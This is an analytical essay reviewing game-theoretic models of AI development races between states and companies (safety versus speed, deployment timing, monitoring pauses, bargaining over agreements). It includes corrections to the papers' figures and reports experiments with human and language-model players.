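At a setback risk of 30 percent (p_r = 0.3), with the other values unchanged, two unsafe developers each earn 1.39 per round, while two safe ones each earn 1. Unsafe work is better for the pair at any setback risk below about 49 percent. Yet by the paper's formulas, conditional safety prevails over unsafe work at any risk above 25 percent. Between 25 and about 49 percent, developers therefore stay safe although they would earn more if they all worked unsafely. The paper's remedy is to promote fast innovation, partly by monitoring less.

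This conclusion is much weaker than the finding that distance eases the pressure. Safety is very expensive in the example, taking half of what a safe developer earns. If it cost 0.2 per round instead of 1, unsafe work would be better for the pair only at setback risks below 9 percent. "Social welfare" in the paper is also just the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to outsiders. At p_r = 0.3, the gain from being unsafe would disappear if a setback harmed outsiders by two-thirds of what the developer lost.

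The payoff table also wrongly omits the risk of a setback for a conditionally safe developer that meets an always-unsafe one, even though the conditionally safe developer is itself unsafe in every round but the first. Applying the paper's own rule raises the point at which conditional safety prevails from 25 to 49 percent. Unsafe work stops being better for the pair at that same point, so no excess caution remains at these values. Excess caution reappears only if the chance of getting caught is above about 18 percent per round, because safe developers then take so much of the market from rivals that get caught.

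The paper's supplement supports this conclusion. Han and colleagues find that the zone of excess caution shrinks and then disappears when a setback also destroys the rival's earnings. A disaster serious enough to concern two states would probably harm both of them, not only the one that caused it.

### A long race with no extra danger

The model's main weakness is that the risk of a setback depends on the share of rounds in which a developer is unsafe, not the number of unsafe rounds. A developer that is always unsafe faces a 60 percent risk whether the race lasts ten rounds or a million. In reality, the risk of a disaster grows the longer a developer is unsafe.

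If each unsafe round carries a hazard of 1.37 percent, the total risk is the same 60 percent over the 67 rounds that an unsafe developer needs when W = 100. The total risk falls to about 9 percent at W = 10 and rises to over 99.9 percent at W = 1,000. With this hazard per round, exploiting a safe rival stops being worthwhile at about 120 rounds instead of 7,400.

The correction strengthens the case that a distant prize favours safety, and it removes most of the case for encouraging risk. It also exposes the model's assumption that safe developers never have accidents, which makes a long race between them perfectly safe. If a safe round carried even a hundredth of the risk of an unsafe one, a developer that was safe for 10,000 rounds would have a 75 percent chance of a setback.

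The three strategies also leave out a less risky way to cheat. A state whose rival stays safe needs only two unsafe rounds to finish a full step ahead and take everything. Under the paper's rule, the risk of a setback from those two rounds is about 1.2 percent in a 100-round race and 0.012 percent in a 10,000-round race, so brief cheating is safer in a longer race. If the hazard per unsafe round is fixed, the risk is 2.7 percent at any length. A state might behave well for decades and still have a strong reason to skip one particular test.

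### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, after seeing the rival's last move and both sides' progress.

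Speed, market income and safety costs were the same as in the 2019 example, but there were no inspections. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps when it ended won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

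People played unsafely 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't. A person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe play either. The higher rate in the 10 percent group is only modest evidence that people responded to risk. The researchers added that group later, its members came from a different mix of countries, and the difference isn't statistically significant in the regressions that allow for paired players influencing each other.

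These results fit the theory poorly. With strong imitation, the experiment's evolutionary model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent, and almost entirely safe play at 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the data only by making imitation very weak and random experimentation common, and payoffs then have little influence on how people play.

The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The analysis was exploratory, but the effect is large and appears in every version of the main regression.

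The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. When the player had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate has the opposite sign, meaning that players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Selection could explain part of this, because people who like unsafe play get ahead by playing that way.

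The rules also give a losing player a reason other than fear to be unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to win can collect the higher income from unsafe work at no risk. A state that loses an AI race can still be harmed by its own accidents. Formal results on laggards are a better guide to how a state that is behind would act, though they also disagree.

Fernández Domingos and Han kept the expected length of the race at nine rounds in every group, although the instructions mistakenly said ten. Spread over nine rounds, the prize was worth almost three times the market income, so the prize was near for everyone.

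Simply adding rounds wouldn't test the 2019 prediction either, because unsafe work in this game doesn't bring the finish any closer. Against a rival that is always safe, constant unsafe play is advantageous if the maximum risk is below about 52 percent in a nine-round race and about 56 percent in a ninety-round race, so the longer race, if anything, slightly increases the incentive to be unsafe. A proper test would need a finish line that players reach sooner by being unsafe, and groups that start at different distances from it.

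### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports on the same game with language models as the players. Seven models each played 30 two-player races against a copy of themselves, ten at each risk level. The paper compares the resulting 420 records of play with 340 from the human experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk of a setback, as their rates of unsafe play show:

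| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.4% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch in the theory. It almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but individual people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while most of the models varied little.

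Falling behind had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the researchers told it that it was a risk-seeking executive, it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect here too, since a model that is often unsafe will often be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position, but instructions about its appetite for risk moved that rate close to zero or 100 percent. Across the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

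It isn't clear that the models followed the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. The paper reports a comprehension test for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not for the seven models in the main comparison. The smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The other seven may well do better.

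Pham and colleagues also kept the average race at nine rounds, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of expected length. They did vary the number of players, and GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. These results don't match the 2019 model, which predicts that unsafe behaviour rises steadily with the number of players when the prize is near. However, the income per round and the wording of the prompt changed along with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

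## Deploying now or waiting to learn

In Han and colleagues' race model, an unsafe method is as dangerous in the last round as in the first. Real technologies often become safer over time, because the people who run them learn how they fail. A state that waits can therefore deploy the same system at lower risk.

How much a state gains by waiting depends on what it does in the meantime. In Gan's model of AI companies, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds.

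### A choice between waiting and two versions

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this choice for two rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The November 2022 version is labelled "preliminary" but may be the latest, since Fudenberg and Koh still cite the 2022 version in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each state can see the other's level. At the end of every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and then decides whether to wait or deploy. *Full deployment* means using the strongest version the state's knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can also choose *partial deployment*, a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

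Below level 3, an attempt to deploy can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hits both states. Stronger versions fail less often. If the states deploy different versions, the stronger one gets the first try, so a leader can win before a laggard's attempt goes wrong. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1, where e is enmity, as in the 2013 Oxford model. Because e is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

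In this model, states spend nothing to stay in the race and don't discount the future, so they choose based only on how they expect the race to end.

### How a safer technology can raise the total risk

In the paper's example with low enmity (e = 0.3), the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each state has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up. Partial deployment carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. A level-1 version fails harmlessly half the time, and a level-2 version 5 percent of the time. Stafford and colleagues then vary the disaster risk of full deployment.

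If that risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy fully. From about 17 to 20 percent, the laggard can hold back. Above about 20 percent, the leader can too. Solving the model at four levels of risk gives the total chance that the race ends in disaster:

| Risk of full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
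| 10% | full | full | full | 11% |
| 16% | full | full | full | 17% |
| 18% | partial | waits | full | 9% |
| 25% | waits | waits | partial | 4% |

At 16 percent, the leader would deploy partially if it could count on the laggard to wait. But the laggard is about to deploy a version it barely understands, so the leader deploys fully to win first. At 18 percent, the laggard no longer considers deployment worth the risk, so the leader can deploy partially.

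The leader later switches from partial deployment to waiting, even though the risk of partial deployment hasn't changed, because it has less to fear from the laggard catching up while the leader works towards mastery. Above about 20 percent, two states that are level would deploy only the weaker version.

Now suppose engineers make full deployment safer, cutting its risk from 18 to 16 percent. The total chance of disaster rises from 9 to 17 percent, because both states start deploying fully. This is an example of *risk compensation*, in which people take more risk with something once it becomes safer. To lower the total chance of disaster, the engineers would have to get the risk of full deployment below about 9 percent. If they started from 25 percent, no improvement to full deployment alone would be enough. Even cutting its risk to 5 percent, the same as partial deployment, would raise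 the total from 4 percent to about 5.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. Major militaries had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes, but a modest gain in reliability could persuade a government that they are safe enough. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until these reduce the risk substantially.

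That advice applies only if the states were restrained to begin with. Where the model has several equilibria, the paper reports only the safest. At a risk of 18 percent, there is another equilibrium in which both states deploy fully at once because each expects the other to, and the total chance of disaster is 19 percent. In that case, cutting the risk to 16 percent helps. Higher enmity has a similar effect. With e = 0.6, the laggard gambles until full deployment carries a risk of about 31 percent, so over a much wider range of risks it is already gambling and safety work can't make it less restrained.

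The example also shows that caution affects the length of the race more than the length affects caution. The race nearly always ends in its first period when both states deploy fully, but lasts more than three periods on average when both hold back.

Slower learning also lengthens the race, but it doesn't make the states more careful. If each state's chance of moving up falls from 25 to 5 percent per period, a level of knowledge takes 20 periods to gain instead of 4. When full deployment carries a 25 percent risk, this change leads the leader to switch from waiting to partial deployment, and the total chance of disaster rises from 4 to nearly 10 percent. The leader prefers its choice only very slightly in both cases, so this isn't good evidence that slow races are dangerous. It does show that extra time doesn't help a state that expects its rival to learn just as fast.

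### When a laggard gambles

Suppose a laggard is deciding whether to deploy while its rival waits. The attempt ends the race with some probability, p, by winning it or by causing a disaster. The laggard gains by trying if

p × (expected loss from carrying on) > chance of disaster.

Suppose p is 50 percent, made up of a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 30 percent chance of victory. A laggard that is otherwise certain to lose expects a loss of e by waiting, so it deploys early if e is above 0.4. If waiting gives it an even chance of winning, and no disaster would happen in the meantime, its expected loss from waiting falls to e/2, and it deploys early only if e is above 0.8. A laggard with worse technology may also decide to wait. If p is 25 percent and the chance of disaster is still 20 percent, even a laggard that is otherwise certain to lose deploys early only if e is above 0.8.

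A laggard is therefore dangerous when it hates losing, has technology good enough to be worth trying, and doesn't expect to catch up. A close race can be safer than an uneven one because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

The difference can be large. Stafford and colleagues illustrate it with a full-deployment risk of 11 percent and a partial-deployment risk of 1 percent. If we add an enmity of 0.95 and a level-1 version that ends the race 14.5 percent of the time it is tried, the model gives a total chance of disaster of 39 percent if one state starts behind, and under 7 percent if both start at level 2. The state that is behind tries to win even though its attempt is three times as likely to cause a disaster, because it regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 it doesn't try, and the total is about 6.5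 percent whether or not the race is close.

A long contest would reduce this danger if the laggard could realistically hope to catch up, but would increase it if the laggard had time to become capable enough to gamble but not to catch up. These examples assume that the laggard is a calculating state. The evidence from people is weaker, because falling behind had a barely significant effect in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

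A leader could also share other discoveries with the laggard in return for its agreement not to pursue the dangerous technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this pact in *The IAEA Solution*. In their model, when the prize is large, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* leaves out running costs, which matter greatly in a war of attrition. Its discussion does raise the possibility that a state might deploy a risky system just to end an expensive race. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because a state under that much strain could usually invest in another source of advantage. They couldn't name a clear historical case in which research costs alone became unsustainable. AI may challenge that view, since its research needs enormous data centres.

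### What rivals know, and how much a small lead matters

States in that model always know who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary what the two sides know. They keep the scoring of the 2013 model, capability minus safety, but add luck, so that the higher score usually wins instead of always winning. *Decisiveness*, m, measures how much a lead in score matters. A state with a lead of k wins with probability

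1/(1 + exp(−mk)).

Two states that know they are equally capable choose their safety level s by the same trade-off as in the 2013 model, except that trimming it by a small amount ε now raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. Gain and loss then balance at

s = 2/(me), or complete safety if m is no more than 2/e.

With an enmity of 0.9, decisiveness makes an enormous difference:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level of two equals | Chance of disaster |
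|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |

When luck mostly decides the race, cutting a safety corner buys very little. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, equals cut almost everything.

Two states that discover they are far apart in capability cut fewer safety corners, because neither can change the result much. If they discover that they are close, both cut more corners to get ahead. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6, and safer when it is below. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a weak state doesn't know it is hopelessly behind and cuts corners hoping that its rival is even weaker. States that don't know their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

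This seems to contradict the finding that a close race can be safer. Roussel and colleagues also find that near-equals are the most tempted to race, while a larger gap can lead the frontrunner to pause and the laggard to keep racing. The results differ mostly because the models give a state that is level with its rival different options. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that state can deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or wait for mastery with an even chance of getting there first. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, it chooses its safety level once, and any reduction immediately improves its odds of winning. A close race is safer only if a state that is slightly behind can expect another chance later.

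Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a race goes on. Their best example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the US and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Secrecy and spending rose, and the United States went ahead with its first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose along with decisiveness, and the drop in publishing doesn't by itself show that scientists did less testing.

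Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The episode shows that a state can rush because it wrongly thinks it is losing, though it concerns how many missiles the United States built, not how well it tested them.

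In the model so far, only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. In a contest that lasts decades, both states will probably have systems running, and either could cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety level count too, which means each state gets less of the benefit of its own safety. With enmity at 0.9 and neither state knowing its capability, counting both levels equally lowers the safety level each state chooses by 45 percent, provided the original level was below complete safety.

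The model does not include dates, and the paper leaves the question of how decisiveness changes over time to later work. If decisiveness rises as the technology matures, states in a long contest will be careful at first and reckless later. A government that believes the later period has begun will act recklessly whether or not it has, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against hype about rapid progress.

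### The fear of being second

In the models so far, a worse disaster makes states more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first circulated in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion for a preemption race. Let π be the chance that AGI is safe, which rises with research time. Deploying costs I, a safe AGI is worth V to the winner, and a disaster costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

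- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- coming second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. Deployment is worth its risk only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, because there each state deploys at an expected loss to avoid coming second.

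With I = 10, D = 200 and π = 80 percent, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling D to 400 leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper limit to 112.5. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that doesn't launch can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The fear works backwards from the end of the race. Suppose V is 50 and both states intend to wait until AGI is 95 percent likely to be safe:

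| Chance that AGI is safe | Payoff from going first | Payoff from coming second |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 27.5 | −10 |
| 90% | 15 | −20 |
| 80% | −10 | −40 |
| 60% | −60 | −80 |
| 20% | −160 | −160 |

Each state would do better to deploy just before the planned date than to risk coming second. Its rival can foresee this and deploy slightly earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date until the payoffs from deploying first and coming second are equal, which here happens when AGI is only 20 percent likely to be safe. Both states would have preferred to wait, and they lose research time that could have made AGI safer.

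The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state doesn't deploy now, the other will. Suppose instead that preparing to deploy takes so long that safety rises from 80 to 90 percent in the meantime. A state that goes first at 80 percent gets −10. If both wait and then have an even chance of going first at 90 percent, each expects −2.5. Waiting is now better for a state that expects its rival to wait, but deploying is still better for one that expects its rival to deploy. The size of the disaster also matters again. If D is 400, a state gets −50 by going first and expects −22.5 if both wait, so the advantage of waiting grows from 7.5 to 27.5.

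A long contest therefore allows learning only if neither side expects the other to deploy first. Having decades available doesn't assure either side of this. If safety is at 80 percent and improves by only one point in the time it takes to prepare, a state again does better to deploy first, even if its rival is waiting for the next opportunity. A long race could easily have both slow learning and quick deployment, which is the worst combination.

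A state that distrusts its rival's engineering has more reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 percent, then with D = 200 it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it, to prevent the rival from using its version. In this situation, a larger potential disaster speeds up deployment. Tan concludes that a *warning shot*, a serious but survivable accident, wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. That conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody is about to deploy. Earlier in a contest, an accident could show both sides that they would benefit from waiting.

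Tan considers three ways to change the situation:

- **Sharing the prize.** In the 80 percent example, the suicide region disappears once the loser receives about 44 percent of the prize.
- **Liability.** A state that deploys without safety certification would forfeit a deposit. To match the interests of both states together, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. It would also need an authority able to collect from a great power.
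- **Monitoring.** If a state can verify that its rival is years from being able to deploy, it can safely keep testing. Once the rival gets close, the same information tells a state that it is about to lose, and may trigger the rush it was meant to prevent.

Of these, only monitoring depends directly on how long the contest lasts. It makes the early part of a long contest safer but does not change the danger at the end.

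Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, asks whether learning could eventually close the suicide region by itself. If the winner takes everything, it can't, because the region exists as long as any risk remains. If the loser keeps a share S of the prize, the region exists only while

D > I × S/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

With S = 10 percent and the other values unchanged, it closes when AGI is 99.4 percent likely to be safe. Reaching that level takes 51 years at a learning rate of 10 percent a year, and 25 years at 20 percent. Kapelko proposes to speed this up with a body that arranges cooperation between AI developers and spends its fees on safety research. The plan works only if the research doesn't also make AI more capable, and both sides would still have to hold off deploying during the intervening decades.

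### How long a wait can last

Even a verified pause may become harder to keep the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models two countries that stop advancing their AI but continue safety research, while their stock of computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader. Two years later, it would need less than six months, because it could do the same research with far more computing power. The other country has less and less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret advance takes more and more monitoring.

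In Gan's example, both countries gain enough from the pause to pay for that monitoring for 18.9 months. The pause can last 25.5 months if they also commit to extra safety research and can verify it, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and an unusually fast period of AI progress, so the direction of these effects is more believable than the exact number of months. Learning during the pause makes the eventual deployment safer, but growing computing power makes it easier for one side to end the pause early. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplies many of Gan's numbers, proposes a pause of five years.

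## Patience, retaliation and bargaining in repeated dealings

A pause lasts only while neither side gains by breaking it. Rivals that expect to face each other for decades can remove that gain by threatening to punish a breach later. A state may test its systems properly this year because cutting corners would lead its rival to do the same from next year on. If so, a long contest could make both sides more careful even without a treaty.

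### What a state loses by cheating

The standard model of repeated dealings is the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Every year, two states each choose whether to test properly or cheat by skimping on tests. Each gets 3 points if both test and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they played for only one year, each state would score higher by cheating whatever its rival did, so both would cheat and get 1 point instead of 3.

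Repetition can change this. Suppose each state tests until the other cheats, and then cheats forever, a strategy called the *grim trigger*. Let w be the weight a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Testing every year is worth 3/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in total. Testing is at least as good when

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

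Few governments value a payoff next year at only half as much as the same payoff this year. With a weight of 0.9, or a discount rate of about 11 percent, testing is worth 30 and cheating 14.

The contest might also end, after which the rival could no longer retaliate. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that one side wins outright, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and restraint survives. If the chance is 50 percent, the weight falls to 0.45 and restraint fails. The break-even chance is 44 percent a year, which means the contest has an expected length of two and a quarter years. On this account, a state has ample reason to test if it expects decades of rivalry, but not if it expects a decisive result within two years.

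This calculation assumes that cheating has no effect on who wins. In the contest with a 10 percent chance of ending each year, each side normally has a 5 percent chance of winning that year. Testing is worth 15.8 and cheating 9.3, so the threat of retaliation is worth 6.5. If the prize is 200, that threat is too weak to deter cheating once a year of it raises a state's chance of winning from 5 to about 8.3 percent at its rival's expense. States can therefore have reason to skip tests even when the contest is likely to last for years, if skipping them makes winning sufficiently more likely.

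Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat every year, each does best by cheating too, however much it cares about the future.

### When cheating goes unnoticed

The yearly model assumes that a state learns of cheating within a year. Satellite images can show how many data centres a rival has, but not which tests its engineers skipped. If cheating stays hidden for n years, the cheating state collects 5 in each of them, and restraint lasts only if wⁿ is at least 0.5. When w is 0.9, restraint fails if a state can hide its cheating for seven years, and when w is 0.81, four years is enough.

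Detection may also be a matter of luck. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives each country 2.5 for keeping to a pause, 3.2 for a secret advance that its rival doesn't catch in time, and 1.0 for an open race. A country keeps to the pause if its chance of getting caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

This is the same ratio as in the repeated game, with the chance of detection replacing the weight on the future. The requirement is modest, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Monitoring at that level would use up more than half of what each country gains from the pause at the start.

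Retaliation also has to be credible. A state that catches its rival taking risks must be willing to take more risks itself. In Gan's example, a country does slightly better by resuming the race than by staying paused while its rival advances. But if it valued survival itself, apart from any strategic advantage, more than three times as much as Gan assumes, it would do better to stay paused, and the rival could cheat without fear of a response. A government that is very afraid of disaster may therefore be bad at deterring a reckless one.

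### Bargaining over the terms

The discussion so far has assumed only one kind of restraint, which the states either practise or don't. Real states would have to agree on which systems need testing, who may inspect them and at what level of capability both should stop. A freeze at today's levels would favour the leader, while one after the laggard had caught up would favour the laggard.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a long future makes the terms of an agreement harder to settle, because states have more reason to hold out for a better deal when it will last for decades. The patience that lets states keep an agreement can therefore also delay their reaching one.

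His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between two agreements, and each prefers a different one. Either agreement gives one state a benefit of z per year and the other 1 − z. Until one state gives way, neither gets any benefit and each loses c per year. In the second phase, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma using grim trigger strategies. A state that cheats gets a benefit of a per year until its rival notices, which takes time Δ.

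Each state has to look ahead to the second phase before it bargains. If r is the discount rate, a state will keep an agreement that gives it z only when

e^(−rΔ) ≥ (a − z)/(a + c).

The left side is the weight on payoffs after the rival has noticed. If a = 2 and c = 1, that weight must be at least 0.5 for an equal split to hold. For a split of 70 to 30, it must be at least 0.57, because the side with 30 is more tempted to cheat. If neither agreement would hold, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. If only one would hold, they have no choice of agreement to bargain over, and Fearon expects the state that would have preferred the other to accept this one at once.

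If both agreements would hold, the bargaining becomes a war of attrition. Call the larger share x and the smaller share y. The prize is the difference between them for as long as the agreement lasts, (x − y)/r. By holding out, a state gives up the smaller share and goes on losing c. Dividing this cost by the prize gives the concession rate, as in Maynard Smith's model, and with equal costs the average delay before agreement is

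(x − y)/(r × (1 + 2c − (x − y))).

The table below uses the 70–30 split and the same values of a and c. Its last column also assumes that both states cheat until they agree and that this carries a disaster hazard of 2 percent a year. This assumption is not in Fearon's model.

| Discount rate | Longest time cheating can stay hidden | Average delay before agreement | Chance of disaster before agreement |
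|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 years | 0.8 years | 1.5% |
| 10% | 5.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.0% |
| 5% | 11.4 years | 3.1 years | 5.8% |
| 2% | 28.4 years | 7.7 years | 13.3% |

Halving the discount rate doubles how long cheating can go undetected without the agreement failing, but it also doubles the delay before states sign. The longer delay matters little to patient states, because a later agreement is worth almost as much to them.

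Fear of disaster would shorten the bargaining, though, because it makes going without an agreement worse. If c rises from 1 to 5, the average delay at a 2 percent discount rate falls from 7.7 years to 1.9. A long stalemate is most likely between patient states that care a lot about the terms and little about the danger.

Negotiators also have less reason to hold out for better terms when an agreement is shorter. At a 2 percent discount rate, the difference between the two deals is worth 20 if the agreement is permanent and 1.9 if it lasts five years. A shorter agreement could therefore help negotiators reach a first deal sooner, but they would have to bargain again when it expired.

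### How far to trust the bargaining model

As in other wars of attrition where each side knows the other's losses, the state that loses less from having no agreement concedes faster, which is hard to believe. Fearon also worked out a version in which each state knows only its own loss, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. In that version, the state that loses less holds out longer and gets its way. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a state with a loss of 1.8 gives up after 2.4 years, and one with a loss of 1.2 gives up after 22 years.

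Fearon puts the average delay in this version at about 1.08/r, or 22 years at that rate. But that is the average time at which the more stubborn side would have quit. Bargaining ends when the first side quits, which by his own formulas takes about 0.31/r on average, or six years. The correction doesn't change his main point, because the delay still grows as the discount rate falls.

The restriction to two possible agreements matters more. In practice, negotiators can compromise between the two. In models where they can make any offer and know how much each side loses by waiting, they usually agree immediately, however patient they are. When each side knows only its own losses, some models predict that delay disappears as waiting becomes less harmful, which is the opposite of Fearon's result, and others predict that it grows without limit. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory doesn't settle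 the question. He defends his version partly by arguing that governments find it hard to make new offers, since each one needs the support of ministries and interest groups at home.

Even with two possible agreements, some equilibria have no delay. In Fearon's example, with a 10 percent discount rate and a high cost of going without an agreement, the chance of agreement within a year is 63 percent in the slowest equilibrium.

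In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others reaching a deal without it. That pressure would be weak in talks on AI if the United States and China are the only states whose restraint matters.

Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the United States didn't bargain seriously. The two countries made progress when they could check each other's conduct from outside. They banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, since each could easily detect the other's, and satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles. By then the hard questions were which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

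His best evidence that a state was deliberately holding out is a June 1955 memo by US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and that the United States shouldn't give up that bargaining power for little in return. This is clearly the reasoning of a war of attrition. But it is one official's view, and the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could have got. If so, there was no shared benefit to bargain over.

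Fearon's central prediction, that more patient states bargain for longer, is hard to test because nobody can measure a government's discount rate directly. He compares long disputes over territory with quick deals between central banks to support a currency. Both fit the prediction, but territorial disputes differ from currency deals in many other ways.

A long future can also do harm when the balance of power is shifting. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) studies repeated bargaining over a resource between two sides whose relative strength changes. Its model predicts that the sides waste more when they are more likely to meet again, and an experiment supported this. A side that expects to weaken has more to fear from a long future, because its rival can't credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger. AI capability can shift quickly, so this commitment problem may be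 a bigger obstacle to agreement than haggling over terms.

Neither argument shows that a patient state will test less than an impatient one. A state that would test properly whatever its rival did will still do so if negotiations deadlock. The delay is dangerous only to the extent that each side's care depends on the other's.

### Keeping pace with safety work

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, safety never improves, however long the states wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds safety work that advances steadily and lets each side choose how fast to develop AI. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. It is about two companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

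Each side can develop at any speed from zero to a fixed maximum. Safety work advances at a speed g, a fraction of that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable side stays within what safety work can handle. Beyond that level, both sides face a hazard of disaster, which would permanently end both their incomes. At full speed, a side's development raises its own income at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

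Fudenberg and Koh compare *racing* with *pacing*. A side that races always develops at full speed. Under pacing, two equal sides both develop at the speed of safety work. If one side is ahead, it may slow down or stop until the other catches up, and then they advance together.

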